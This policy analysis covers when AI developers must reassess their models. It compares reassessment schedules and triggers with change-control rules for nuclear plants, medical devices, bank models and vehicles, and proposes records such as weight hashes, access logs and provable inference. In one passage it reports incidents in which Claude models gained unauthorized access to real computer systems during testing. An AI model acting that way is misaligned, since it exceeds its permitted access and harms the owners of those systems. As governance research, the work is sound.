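| Amazon | 0% | During training, before release and before major updates |
| Meta | 0% | At a first checkpoint, with more tests if the results call for them |
| OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*) | 0% | For deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold |
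| Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI | 0% | None |

The median score is 5%, although METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include commitments on timing. The results differ because METR counted any commitment on when or how often to test. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI all commit to testing at certain stages, but not to testing again after a set time.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, which companies don't always keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Naver's 90% score seems generous, because its framework calls quarterly evaluation a "goal" and the researchers meant to give lower scores for anything short of a firm commitment.

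Anthropic's 100% is also out of date, because it was for a rule that the company replaced in February 2026. Version 3.4 has a calendar deadline but no compute trigger, so it would presumably score lower. OpenAI's zero is incomplete, because it leaves out the company's six-month check, which is in a document that the researchers didn't score.

### The gap after a coverage date

A deadline for publishing a report doesn't limit how long a particular model can go without appearing in one. Suppose Larkfield adopts Anthropic's rules and publishes a report on March 1 that describes its models as of January 30, the earliest coverage date allowed. On January 31, it releases a new model that it doesn't judge significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

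| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Coverage date of the first report | – |
| January 31 | Larkfield releases the model | 0 |
| March 1 | Larkfield publishes the first report, without the model | 29 |
| June 1 | Second report, if Larkfield publishes after three months | 121 |
| September 1 | Last day to publish the second report | 213 |

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows about 3.6-fold in 213 days, nearly enough to meet Anthropic's old fourfold trigger.

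The model might never appear in a report, because each report covers the models publicly deployed on its coverage date. If Larkfield withdrew the model on August 31 and set the second report's coverage date at September 1, neither report would have to mention it, even though customers would have used it for seven months.

Readers would probably have had a system card, since Anthropic publishes one with each model it releases. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, has one (Anthropic, 2026). It came out after the August report's coverage date of July 15. If Anthropic doesn't include it in an earlier report, readers could wait until February 14, between 137 and 166 days after its release, for a report that covers it.

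But a system card can't fully replace a Risk Report. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic said that system cards assess some aspects of risk, particularly potentially dangerous capabilities. Under its policy, a Risk Report must also cover safeguards, estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic added the coverage date in July 2026 so that its staff could write a thorough report without working in last-minute changes. This is reasonable, because a model released the day before a report is due could otherwise delay it. thezvi thought a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Anthropic may include newer information, but doesn't promise that it will be complete. It could make the report more current with little effort by listing, on publication day, every model it has released since the coverage date, with a sentence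 on why each did or didn't need its own analysis.

Outside review adds more delay. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but its review is dated May 8, at least ten weeks after the report came out. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the report didn't cover. The policy now asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report.

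Anthropic's off-cycle updates are meant to cover important models that fall between reports. The rule for public releases applies "when" Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model. This wording suggests that the analysis is due at launch, but the rule sets no explicit deadline. The rule may not require a separate document, since a system card can count as the analysis.

For an internal model, the 30-day period starts only when Anthropic decides that the risks are significantly greater. Suppose Larkfield has the same rule, begins using a model internally on February 10 and concludes on May 10 that it is much riskier than earlier ones. Its analysis would be due on June 9, almost four months after the model entered use. If the deadline were instead 60 days from first use, Larkfield would have to decide and publish by April 11, and deciding slowly wouldn't give it more time.

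### Incidents, broken safeguards and critical reviews

Both of Anthropic's off-cycle triggers depend on a new model posing new risks, so neither applies if an existing model causes an incident or a safeguard fails. The EU Code requires an updated Model Report in either case if the event has "materially undermined" the reasons for accepting the model's risks. OpenAI's examples of triggers include a serious incident and a new use or integration that materially increases risk.

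The Code requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" this. That wording is better than "we determine" because the grounds can exist even if the developer never draws the conclusion. If Larkfield's security team had logged 500 successful attempts to get around Lark 4's refusals, a regulator could argue that an update was due, whatever Larkfield's head of safety believed. "Materially undermined" is still vague, but less so if the original assessment listed the facts it relied on.

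An incident can trigger an assessment only after someone notices it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards in a third-party test environment, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

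According to Axios, Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers got the new estimate quickly only because a scheduled report was due. If Anthropic had found the incidents in late August, its policy would have allowed it to keep the "very low" rating until the following report, up to six months later, though the law might have required it to tell regulators sooner.

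Scheduled reports can also miss a safeguard that isn't working. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, its bioweapons filters weren't running on contractors' chats. The Next Web reported that Anthropic disclosed this in its second report, at least three and a half months after the problem ended. Anthropic's policy allows this kind of delay, but anyone relying on the first report had no warning until then.

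Developers can find such failures sooner by deciding beforehand what evidence would show that a safeguard is working. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this for models under its stricter deployment safeguards, along with regular reviews of the system's performance. None of the twelve frameworks set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed. If Larkfield set that limit and tested against it every month, a result of 3% would be a dated event, and nobody would have to debate whether it was material.

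Changes outside the company are harder to write into a trigger. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on monitoring external risks, such as attackers becoming more skilled or elicitation becoming cheaper. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, and Meta scored 25%, partly for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. Larkfield could name a few such changes in advance, though not all of them. For example, it could review its assessment whenever a government agency warns of a new type of AI-enabled attack that Lark 4 might be able to carry out.

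An assessment can also lose its value when someone finds a flaw in its reasoning. In its updated review of the February report, METR concluded that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and promised a further review if the revisions materially changed its opinion. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a new assessment after a critical review. Larkfield could require itself to respond to the criticism or redo the section within a set number of days whenever an outside reviewer finds a section inadequate.

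### Fixed intervals or an assessment at every release

Testing every model before release provides evidence before the public is exposed to the model, which no schedule can guarantee. Anthropic briefly used a rule of this kind. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that model, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. Two weeks later, its new policy moved the main risk analysis to a schedule.

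Assessing on a schedule takes less expert time if a company releases models often. If Larkfield releases ten models a year and a full assessment takes its experts a month, assessing each model would take ten months, while a twice-yearly report would take two. A scheduled report can also analyze similar models together and include internal models that are never released. The experts writing it may face less pressure to finish quickly, because no product launch depends on the report.

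Companies can game a schedule, though. Larkfield could release its riskiest model the day after a coverage date, or withdraw one just before the next. Companies can also get around release-based rules, for example by calling a new model an update or keeping it in "preview" for months. Applying both rules leaves a company fewer ways to avoid an assessment, because a model that arrives just after a coverage date still needs a test before release, and one that never gets a formal release still has to be covered in the next scheduled report.

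The Code combines time limits with triggering events. It requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and, for the most capable models, at least every six months afterward unless an exception applies. Between full assessments, it requires lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points". METR's example framework suggests running these tests after each doubling of effective compute and each phase of post-training, and before giving a model new tools or giving new teams access to it. The developer does a fuller assessment if the results warrant one.

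This is a lot of testing, and Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that too many deadlines can make the tests worse. The lighter tests therefore need to be mostly automatic, so that experts have time for the full assessments. A company could also stagger its work, for example by reassessing biological risks in January and cyber risks in April, as long as no result became more than six months old.

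Missing a deadline should also have a consequence. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to restrict a model whose scheduled reassessment is overdue. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on would be excessive for a three-day delay, especially if the delay improved the tests. Larkfield could instead announce any missed deadline the next day and give its testers two more weeks. If they still hadn't finished, it would stop giving the model new tools or opening it to new groups of users until the testers finished.

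## How nuclear, medical, banking and vehicle rules define a change that needs review

Nuclear plants, medical devices, banks' risk models and cars all change after regulators approve them, and regulators could not review every change. So the rules for all four let the company make the first decision about whether a change needs review, as AI safety frameworks do. But the company must compare the change with something a regulator has already accepted, and the regulator can challenge its decision.

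### Nuclear plants

The operator of a US nuclear plant describes the plant and its possible accidents in a final safety analysis report. To change the plant, it follows a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The operator needs a license amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it makes a change that would do any of these eight things:

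1. Make an accident in the report more frequent, by more than a minimal amount.
2. Make a malfunction of important safety equipment more likely, by more than a minimal amount.
3. Make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse.
4. Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse.
5. Create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't cover.
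6. Create the possibility of an equipment malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
8. Depart from the report's methods of analysis.

Suppose a nuclear plant operator wants to replace the analog controllers on two emergency cooling pumps with digital ones. The operator first checks whether a more specific regulation covers the change, and whether the change would require amending the technical specifications in its license. If neither applies, it screens the change to see whether the rule covers it. The rule covers only modifications that affect a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. The new controllers are covered because they determine when the pumps start, but repainting the pump room wouldn't be.

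The operator then checks the change against the eight criteria. The digital controllers may break down less often than the old ones, so they pass the second criterion. But both run the same software, so one bug could stop both pumps at once. If the safety report considered only the loss of a single pump, losing both would be a malfunction with a new result, and the operator would need an amendment before installing the controllers, even if they are more reliable.

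In 1999, NRC staff set a numerical threshold for a "minimal" increase in the consequences of an accident. Without one, "minimal" could be as vague as "significantly". According to a letter from an NRC advisory committee, an increase is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated result and the regulatory limit, and if the result stays within a separate guideline for that type of accident. If the calculated radiation dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25, a change could increase the dose by at most 2 rem. The committee complained that the staff hadn't sufficiently justified the 10% figure, although the industry had agreed to it.

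Small increases can also add up, because the safety report is considered to include the changes the operator has already made under the rule. Each change therefore moves the reference point for the next. After the first change, the gap is 18 rem, so the next change can add up to 1.8 rem. Seven such changes would use up more than half the original gap, although the separate guideline sets a ceiling.

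The operator must keep a written evaluation that explains why each change didn't need an amendment. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation. It keeps records of plant changes until the license ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. An inspector could read the evaluation of the pump controllers years later and ask why it didn't cover the shared software.

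Modifications that the operator screens out are harder to check. The rule's record-keeping clause covers only changes, tests and experiments, and these modifications aren't "changes" as the rule defines the word. Unless another rule or the operator's own procedures require a record, decisions to end the process at this early stage could be the least documented.

### Medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a later change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) acknowledges that "major" and "significant" have sometimes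 led the agency and manufacturers to different interpretations. To narrow the disagreement, it provides a flowchart with four main questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer documents it and stops.
2. Does the change only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, the manufacturer again documents it and stops.
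3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or does it add or alter a safeguard that prevents such harm? If so, the device probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could the change significantly affect how well the device performs its medical purpose? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k). If not, the manufacturer documents its reasoning.

One of the FDA's examples is a surgical robot that stops moving when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The manufacturer widens the tolerance to prevent false alarms, and its own analysis finds that the wider tolerance is still safe. The change isn't about cybersecurity and doesn't restore the old specification, so the manufacturer reaches the third question. The answer is yes because the change loosens a safeguard against serious injury. The manufacturer can't use its own finding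 of safety to skip the review. By the same reasoning, Larkfield would need a review if it loosened Lark 4's biology filter to stop it from blocking too many harmless questions.

The word "could" also helps with the problem of having to test a model to learn whether it needs testing. A manufacturer first judges from the nature of the change whether it could have a significant effect. If it could, the manufacturer still needs a 510(k) even when test results are good. If the manufacturer decides that it couldn't, routine tests have to confirm this, and an unexpected result means going through the flowchart again. A change intended to make a device significantly safer probably also needs a new 510(k), because the agency hasn't checked whether the change works.

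For each change, the manufacturer compares the device with the version in its most recent clearance, so small changes since then add up. FDA investigators can ask to see the manufacturer's records. When the manufacturer files a new 510(k), it should also describe relevant earlier changes that it decided didn't need one. The FDA can therefore learn of a questionable decision later, even if no investigator visits.

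#### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers of AI-enabled devices may want to retrain them often. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how they can get some changes approved in advance. A plan describes the specific changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. FDA guidance reissued in August 2025 keeps the same three parts.

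In one example from the 2024 version, an AI model sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect instability stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. Because every version is compared with the original, small losses in detection can't add up to more than the margin over repeated retraining.

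In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan has no tests for prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. A manufacturer also needs one if it makes a planned change but can't follow the planned method. In another example, the maker of software for ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to validate it against a different reference standard, so the advance approval no longer applies.

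Departing from an approved plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

### Bank risk models

EU banks can get permission to use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. These estimates determine the bank's risk-weighted exposure amounts, which affect how much capital it must hold. A model change that lowers these amounts can save the bank money, so the thresholds for model changes in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) apply only to decreases.

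| Effect on risk-weighted amounts | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Lowers the whole group's amount by at least 1.5%, or the amount the model covers by at least 15% | Get permission first |
| Lowers the amount the model covers by at least 5%, without reaching either threshold above | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Any smaller decrease, or an increase | Notify the supervisor afterward, at least once a year |

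Some types of change belong in the first or second category whatever their size. If a bank is in doubt, it must choose the stricter category.

Suppose a bank's mortgage model covers €30 billion of the bank's €200 billion total. If a new version of the model lowers the mortgage amount to €27.6 billion, that amount falls by 8% and the total by 1.2%, so the bank has to give two months' notice. If the new version lowered the mortgage amount to €25.2 billion, the decreases would be 16% and 2.4%, and the bank would need permission.

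The regulation bars banks from splitting a material change into several smaller ones. Without that rule, the bank could make that second change in four equal steps, each lowering the mortgage amount by about 4%, and would only have to report them afterward. The regulation doesn't explain how to tell four parts of one change from four separate changes.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) proposed a clearer rule in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). A bank would have to count changes to one rating system as a single change if it makes them at the same time or if they are of the same nature. It could still split a change that takes more than a year to introduce, but only under a plan it has sent to its supervisor.

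Even this version doesn't require a bank to ask permission for small, unrelated changes that add up to a large one. If a bank made ten such changes in turn, and each lowered the mortgage amount by 4%, together they would lower it by about a third without any single change reaching a threshold. The supervisor would still hear about all ten and could step in.

#### What ten years of thresholds showed

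In the draft, the EBA also concluded that the current categories require supervisors to approve too many changes, which leaves them less time to investigate problems they find themselves. Industry respondents said that approval had sometimes taken several years. Such delays can make a bank's model less safe, because some of the changes fix known faults.

The EBA rejected the simplest remedy, which was to drop the list of change types and rely on the percentages alone. It estimated that this would have cut the number of changes needing approval by about 70%, measured over the previous three years, and considered a cut that large unwarranted. Some fundamental changes have little effect on current figures but a large effect at another point in the business cycle. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the EBA expected that to add mostly changes that didn't deserve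 a closer look.

It kept a short list of fundamental changes that always need approval, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network. Most others would need approval only if they crossed a threshold. These figures come from changes that banks reported, so they are better evidence of unnecessary reviews than of changes that banks wrongly kept out of review.

### Vehicles

In many countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle against technical regulations before the manufacturer can sell it. Software updates can later change how the approved brakes or steering behave. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers these updates and the manufacturer's system for managing them.

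The regulation relies on an identifier called an RXSWIN. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes it as a manufacturer-defined number representing all the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under one UN regulation. The "X" stands for the number of that regulation, so the identifier for steering software, which falls under Regulation 79, differs from the one for brakes. The certification company UL notes that the RXSWIN can be read from the vehicle.

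Suppose a carmaker plans an update that redesigns the music player and makes the steering respond faster. It has to consider each part:

1. It identifies which approvals the update could affect. The music player has no bearing on the steering approval, but the new steering software does.
2. It assesses whether the faster response changes anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker needs an extension of the approval.
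3. It records which software versions the steering identifier now represents.

According to itemis, a software company, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions each identifier covers. The rule also applies to updates that a mechanic installs by cable. An inspector could read the number from a car in a parking lot, look up the versions in the carmaker's records and ask for the assessment of those versions. If the car's software didn't match the records, the inspector would know there was a problem without having to judge whether any change was significant.

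The number doesn't prove that the carmaker assessed the steering change correctly. It is also harder to use when a vehicle contains parts with their own approvals. In May 2026, a UN working group was still discussing how identifiers should apply to such parts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. AI developers would face a similar question about models that other companies build into products.

### What regulators can reopen

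In all four industries the company decides first, but regulators get different information and have different ways to respond.

| Rule | Company compares the change with | What the regulator can see | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The safety report, including earlier changes | Summaries at least every 24 months, and the full evaluations | Dispute the operator's reasons for not seeking an amendment |
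| Medical devices | The last cleared device | Records on request, and earlier changes in the next 510(k) | Treat sales without a required clearance as illegal |
| Bank models | The model before the change | An application or a notice for every change | Reclassify a change during the two-month notice period, or act later |
| Vehicles | The approved vehicle type | The identifier in the vehicle and the records behind it | Check whether the software and the records match |

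The banking rule gives the regulator the best chance to correct a mistake before it has consequences, because the supervisor is told about medium-sized changes two months before they are made. A nuclear operator may have run a changed plant for almost two years before the NRC receives a summary of the change.

### Features that could work for AI models

Larkfield could easily adopt a written screening step. It would answer the same short set of questions for every update, including those it considers trivial, to avoid the gap in the nuclear rule. Two of the questions could come almost directly from the FDA: whether the update alters a safeguard, and whether it could create a new way to cause serious harm. For Lark 4.1, the answer to the second question would have been yes as soon as Larkfield planned two months of training on programming tasks, before it had any test scores.

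The nuclear rule also covers tests that use equipment outside the limits described in the safety report, even if nobody modifies the equipment. The same wording would cover a new use of an AI model, for example if Larkfield had assessed Lark 4 as a chat assistant and then let it run code on the company's servers.

Changes to the tests also deserve screening. A nuclear operator needs an amendment to depart from an approved method of analysis, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. The EBA's draft would require banks to give notice before they remove a validation test or lower its pass mark, but let them report stricter tests afterward. Larkfield could adopt a similar rule that lets it add a harder cybersecurity test at any time but requires it to explain why before dropping one.

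The EBA's 70% figure is a reason not to rely only on numbers such as compute or benchmark gains. An AI developer could combine a numerical threshold with a short list of changes that always need an assessment, such as the first use of a new training method, distillation from a more capable model, or the release of weights. The list has to stay short because, as banks found, a long one can overwhelm reviewers and delay fixes.

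To prevent splitting, AI developers would do better to copy the FDA's rule than the banking one. The banking rule groups changes "of the same nature", which would stop Larkfield from dividing one long run of reinforcement learning into three releases but not from alternating between reinforcement learning, distillation and new tools. Under the FDA's rule, developers would compare each release with the last fully assessed model, so they wouldn't have to decide which changes belong together.

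With an identifier like the one in cars, customers would at least know about silent updates such as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o in April 2025. Larkfield could attach a number to every answer from its models, and change the number whenever it changed the weights, filters or standing instructions that an assessment relied on. Customers would have to trust Larkfield to change the number honestly unless an auditor could compare it with the running software.

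Advance approval would suit narrow, repeated changes. Suppose Larkfield often makes quantized copies of its models. It could agree with an outside reviewer on a plan that lets it release a copy if the copy's scores on dangerous tasks are no more than one percentage point above the fully assessed model's and its refusal rate is no lower. Larkfield would test each copy before release, so nobody would have to guarantee beforehand that quantization is harmless. Such a plan would not suit two months of reinforcement learning, because the FDA recommends limiting plans to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

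Larkfield would also have to look for abilities the plan didn't mention. In the patient-monitor example, the manufacturer noticed the new ability and wanted to advertise it. An AI model that learned to find software flaws would be dangerous even if its developer never noticed.

### Where the comparison fails

The older rules depend on an approved description of how the product should behave. In two of the FDA's examples, laboratory software mixes new records with old ones. In the first, programmers had failed to follow a correct specification, so the manufacturer only has to fix the code and document the fix. In the second, the specification was wrong, so the manufacturer has to continue through the flowchart. An AI model has no specification detailed enough to make this distinction. If Larkfield retrains Lark 4 to stop it from deceiving users, Larkfield can't show that it has merely restored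 the model to its approved state.

A list of the claims behind Larkfield's March assessment could partly fill this role, but Larkfield wrote the assessment itself, and no regulator approved it. Any error in that assessment would carry over into every later comparison.

These industries also understand how their products fail better than AI developers do. Six of the eight nuclear criteria concern accidents or malfunctions, and the operator can apply them because it has a report that analyzes such events. A general-purpose AI model can do so many things that almost any large update might create "a possibility for an accident of a different type". A strict reading of that criterion would send nearly every update to review, while a loose reading would catch only the dangers that someone had already imagined.

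Estimating probabilities isn't an easy way to decide which changes need review. The NRC now accepts an industry method as an alternative to the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, and plants can use risk estimates built up over decades. The FDA warns that traditional statistics can't determine the probability of a medical software failure, and advises manufacturers to rely on the severity of the harm if they can't estimate its overall probability. Relying on severity works for devices because many possible failures are minor. Frontier AI developers are trying to prevent catastrophes, so a rule based on severity alone could treat a small update and a large one the same way.

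Banks can also measure every change in euros, but AI developers have no single measure that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

AI models also change faster than banks' credit risk models. When banks asked for lighter treatment of machine learning models that need frequent updates, the EBA replied that credit risk isn't supposed to change often, so such updates should generally be rare. If effective compute for AI grows ninefold a year, it grows by 44% during a two-month notice period like the one for bank models. If approving a change took several years, as some banks reported for their own models, the developer would have replaced the AI model long before the review ended.

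## The records an outside party needs, with a worked case

Nuclear and medical regulators can ask a company why it didn't seek a review. An outside party checking an AI developer would also need the developer's reasons, and enough evidence to tell whether those reasons concern the right model. Six kinds of record would settle most factual disputes.

| Record | What it can prove | How it can mislead | Who publishes it |
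|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models, including internal ones | Which models existed on a given date | It omits a model or puts many under one heading | Anthropic, in part |
| Hashes of weights | Whether two files of weights are identical | The developer runs a different file from the one it hashed | Anyone can compute them for downloadable weights; apparently nobody does for closed models |
| Training-compute log | How much training separates two versions, and on what data | Some jobs run on rented chips or carry the wrong label | Apparently nobody in full |
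| Dated access log | When staff, partners or customers could first use a version | It shows permission to use a model, not actual use | Apparently nobody in full |
| Screening results | How a version scored before the developer made its decision | Testers elicit poorly, or keep only the convenient run | Developers, in some system cards |
| Signed decisions not to reassess | Who decided, when and on what evidence | Someone writes or edits the note afterward | Rarely anyone, though OpenAI explained one decision about safeguards in its GPT-5.3-Codex system card |

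Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has two partial inventories. One appendix lists 19 entries, from Claude 1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, in order of release but without dates. Another sorts the company's models into eight groups. Anthropic put its internal models in one group and wrote that none was more capable than Opus 4.6, but didn't name or count them. Another group holds most of the models that Anthropic or its customers had fine-tuned. Anthropic described their capabilities as "presumably similar" to those of the models they started from and listed their alignment as "Not evaluated".

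Anyone can compare the list of names with the models Anthropic has sold. To check the internal group, a reviewer would have to start from the jobs run on the company's computers. The reviewer could take every job from one week and match it to an inventory entry. A job with no entry would suggest that the inventory is missing a model.

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one weight out of 200 billion gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the hash in Larkfield's March assessment matches the hash of the file on its servers in July, the weights are the same. A mismatch shows only that something changed, since a quantized copy and two months of retraining would both produce a new hash.

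Publishing a hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a company can do it without helping competitors. It can do the same for written decisions. On the day Larkfield decides not to reassess Lark 4.1, it could publish a hash of the signed note and keep the note private. A reviewer who receives the note a year later can confirm that nobody has rewritten it. Larkfield could still hash two opposite notes and later produce whichever suited it, so it should number its notes and write only one for each release.

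Anthropic already has systems that could produce an access log, although it built them to prevent theft. A second employee must approve requests for access to model weights, and the company collects its security logs in one place. A log like this could show the day a model went from ten testers to 2,000 engineers. It wouldn't cover everything, since in February Anthropic wasn't monitoring how customers used the Claude models it had adapted for national security work, which run on classified networks.

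### What a reader can learn from public documents

A customer can tell from Larkfield's July post that Lark 4.1 came out about four months after the assessment it relies on, and that its programming scores had risen. The customer can't find out that the model was used internally for six weeks, that it was trained on a larger model's outputs, or whether anyone decided it didn't need a new assessment.

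A public statement can also be defensible and still give readers the wrong impression. Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI in its own research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Since Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubling, readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from it than its own analysis suggested.

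### Testing a live model from outside

Customers can test whether the model behind a product name has changed by saving a set of prompts, sending them again later and comparing the answers. Because a model's answers vary at random, customers have to compare how often each answer appears.

Suppose a customer repeatedly asks Lark 4 to choose heads or tails, and it chooses heads 50% of the time. A replacement model chooses heads 60% of the time. If the customer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the switch, the test needs about 515 answers from each model. If the replacement chooses heads 52% of the time, the test needs about 13,000 from each. Repeating the test every week for a year would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the weekly results are independent.

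Even a correct alarm shows only that the answers changed. The cause could be new weights, a new filter or an edited system prompt. The test can also miss the changes that matter most. Users noticed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it affected ordinary conversations, but training that made a model better at finding software flaws might hardly change its answers to everyday questions.

The customer also needs baseline answers for comparison. Answers collected on launch day can reveal a later switch, but not whether the company launched the version it had assessed. An assessor could make that check possible by saving answers from the tested checkpoint, though a dishonest provider might recognize the test prompts and send them to that checkpoint instead of the launched model.

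Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that a model cannot be reliably identified from its output alone. It describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves cryptographically that each response came from that model. The software is open source, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

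Proving every response would take far too much computing, but a provider could prove a random sample. If a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as an ordinary response, proving one response in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total. About 300 random proofs would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that used the wrong model for 1% of its responses, as long as the provider couldn't predict which responses it would have to prove. The assessor would also need to record the same commitment when testing the model, because otherwise the proof would connect a response to a set of weights but not to an assessment.

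### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows how much more a reviewer can learn inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, spent August 12 to October 29 at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

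METR saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

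One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz notes that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the higher figure was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than others do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

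These ranges fall on both sides of a doubling, so even this much access didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In its formal review, METR called it plausible that the mid-July models had. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the threshold "has already been crossed". She was writing after METR had examined data through October, which may explain part of the difference, but the policy's wording also allows both views.

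Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz writes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

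A UK House of Commons committee asked for the full report on November 27. On December 4, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, requesting a confidential copy by December 11.

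A reviewer who only had to decide whether an assessment was due could publish far more, because the published information would not help a competitor train a better model. For Lark 4.1, the reviewer would publish "due", "not due" or "record missing", with a date and a hash.

### Logging every computing job

Dean and Larsen would have companies sort their computing jobs into four types: research and development, serving customers, internal use of models, and monitoring. Each company might publish how it divided its compute among these types every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen want this disclosure to start as part of the company's SB 53 framework, so that false reporting could carry a penalty.

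Several fields in the proposed log would help with reassessment. One records whether a model's outputs are used in training, which would reveal the distillation behind Lark 4.1. Others link an agent to the research jobs it started. But for research jobs, including training runs, the log has fields for the owner, code and datasets and no separate field for the model. Larkfield would need to add the hash of each training run's starting checkpoint, or a reviewer might not be able to tell which model the run had changed.

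The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the work it says doesn't improve AI capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute had the wrong label, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project 96% of the time. If only 2% had the wrong label, the sample would include no mislabeled projects more than half the time. Even when the sample included one, readers would need to be able to recognize it from its description.

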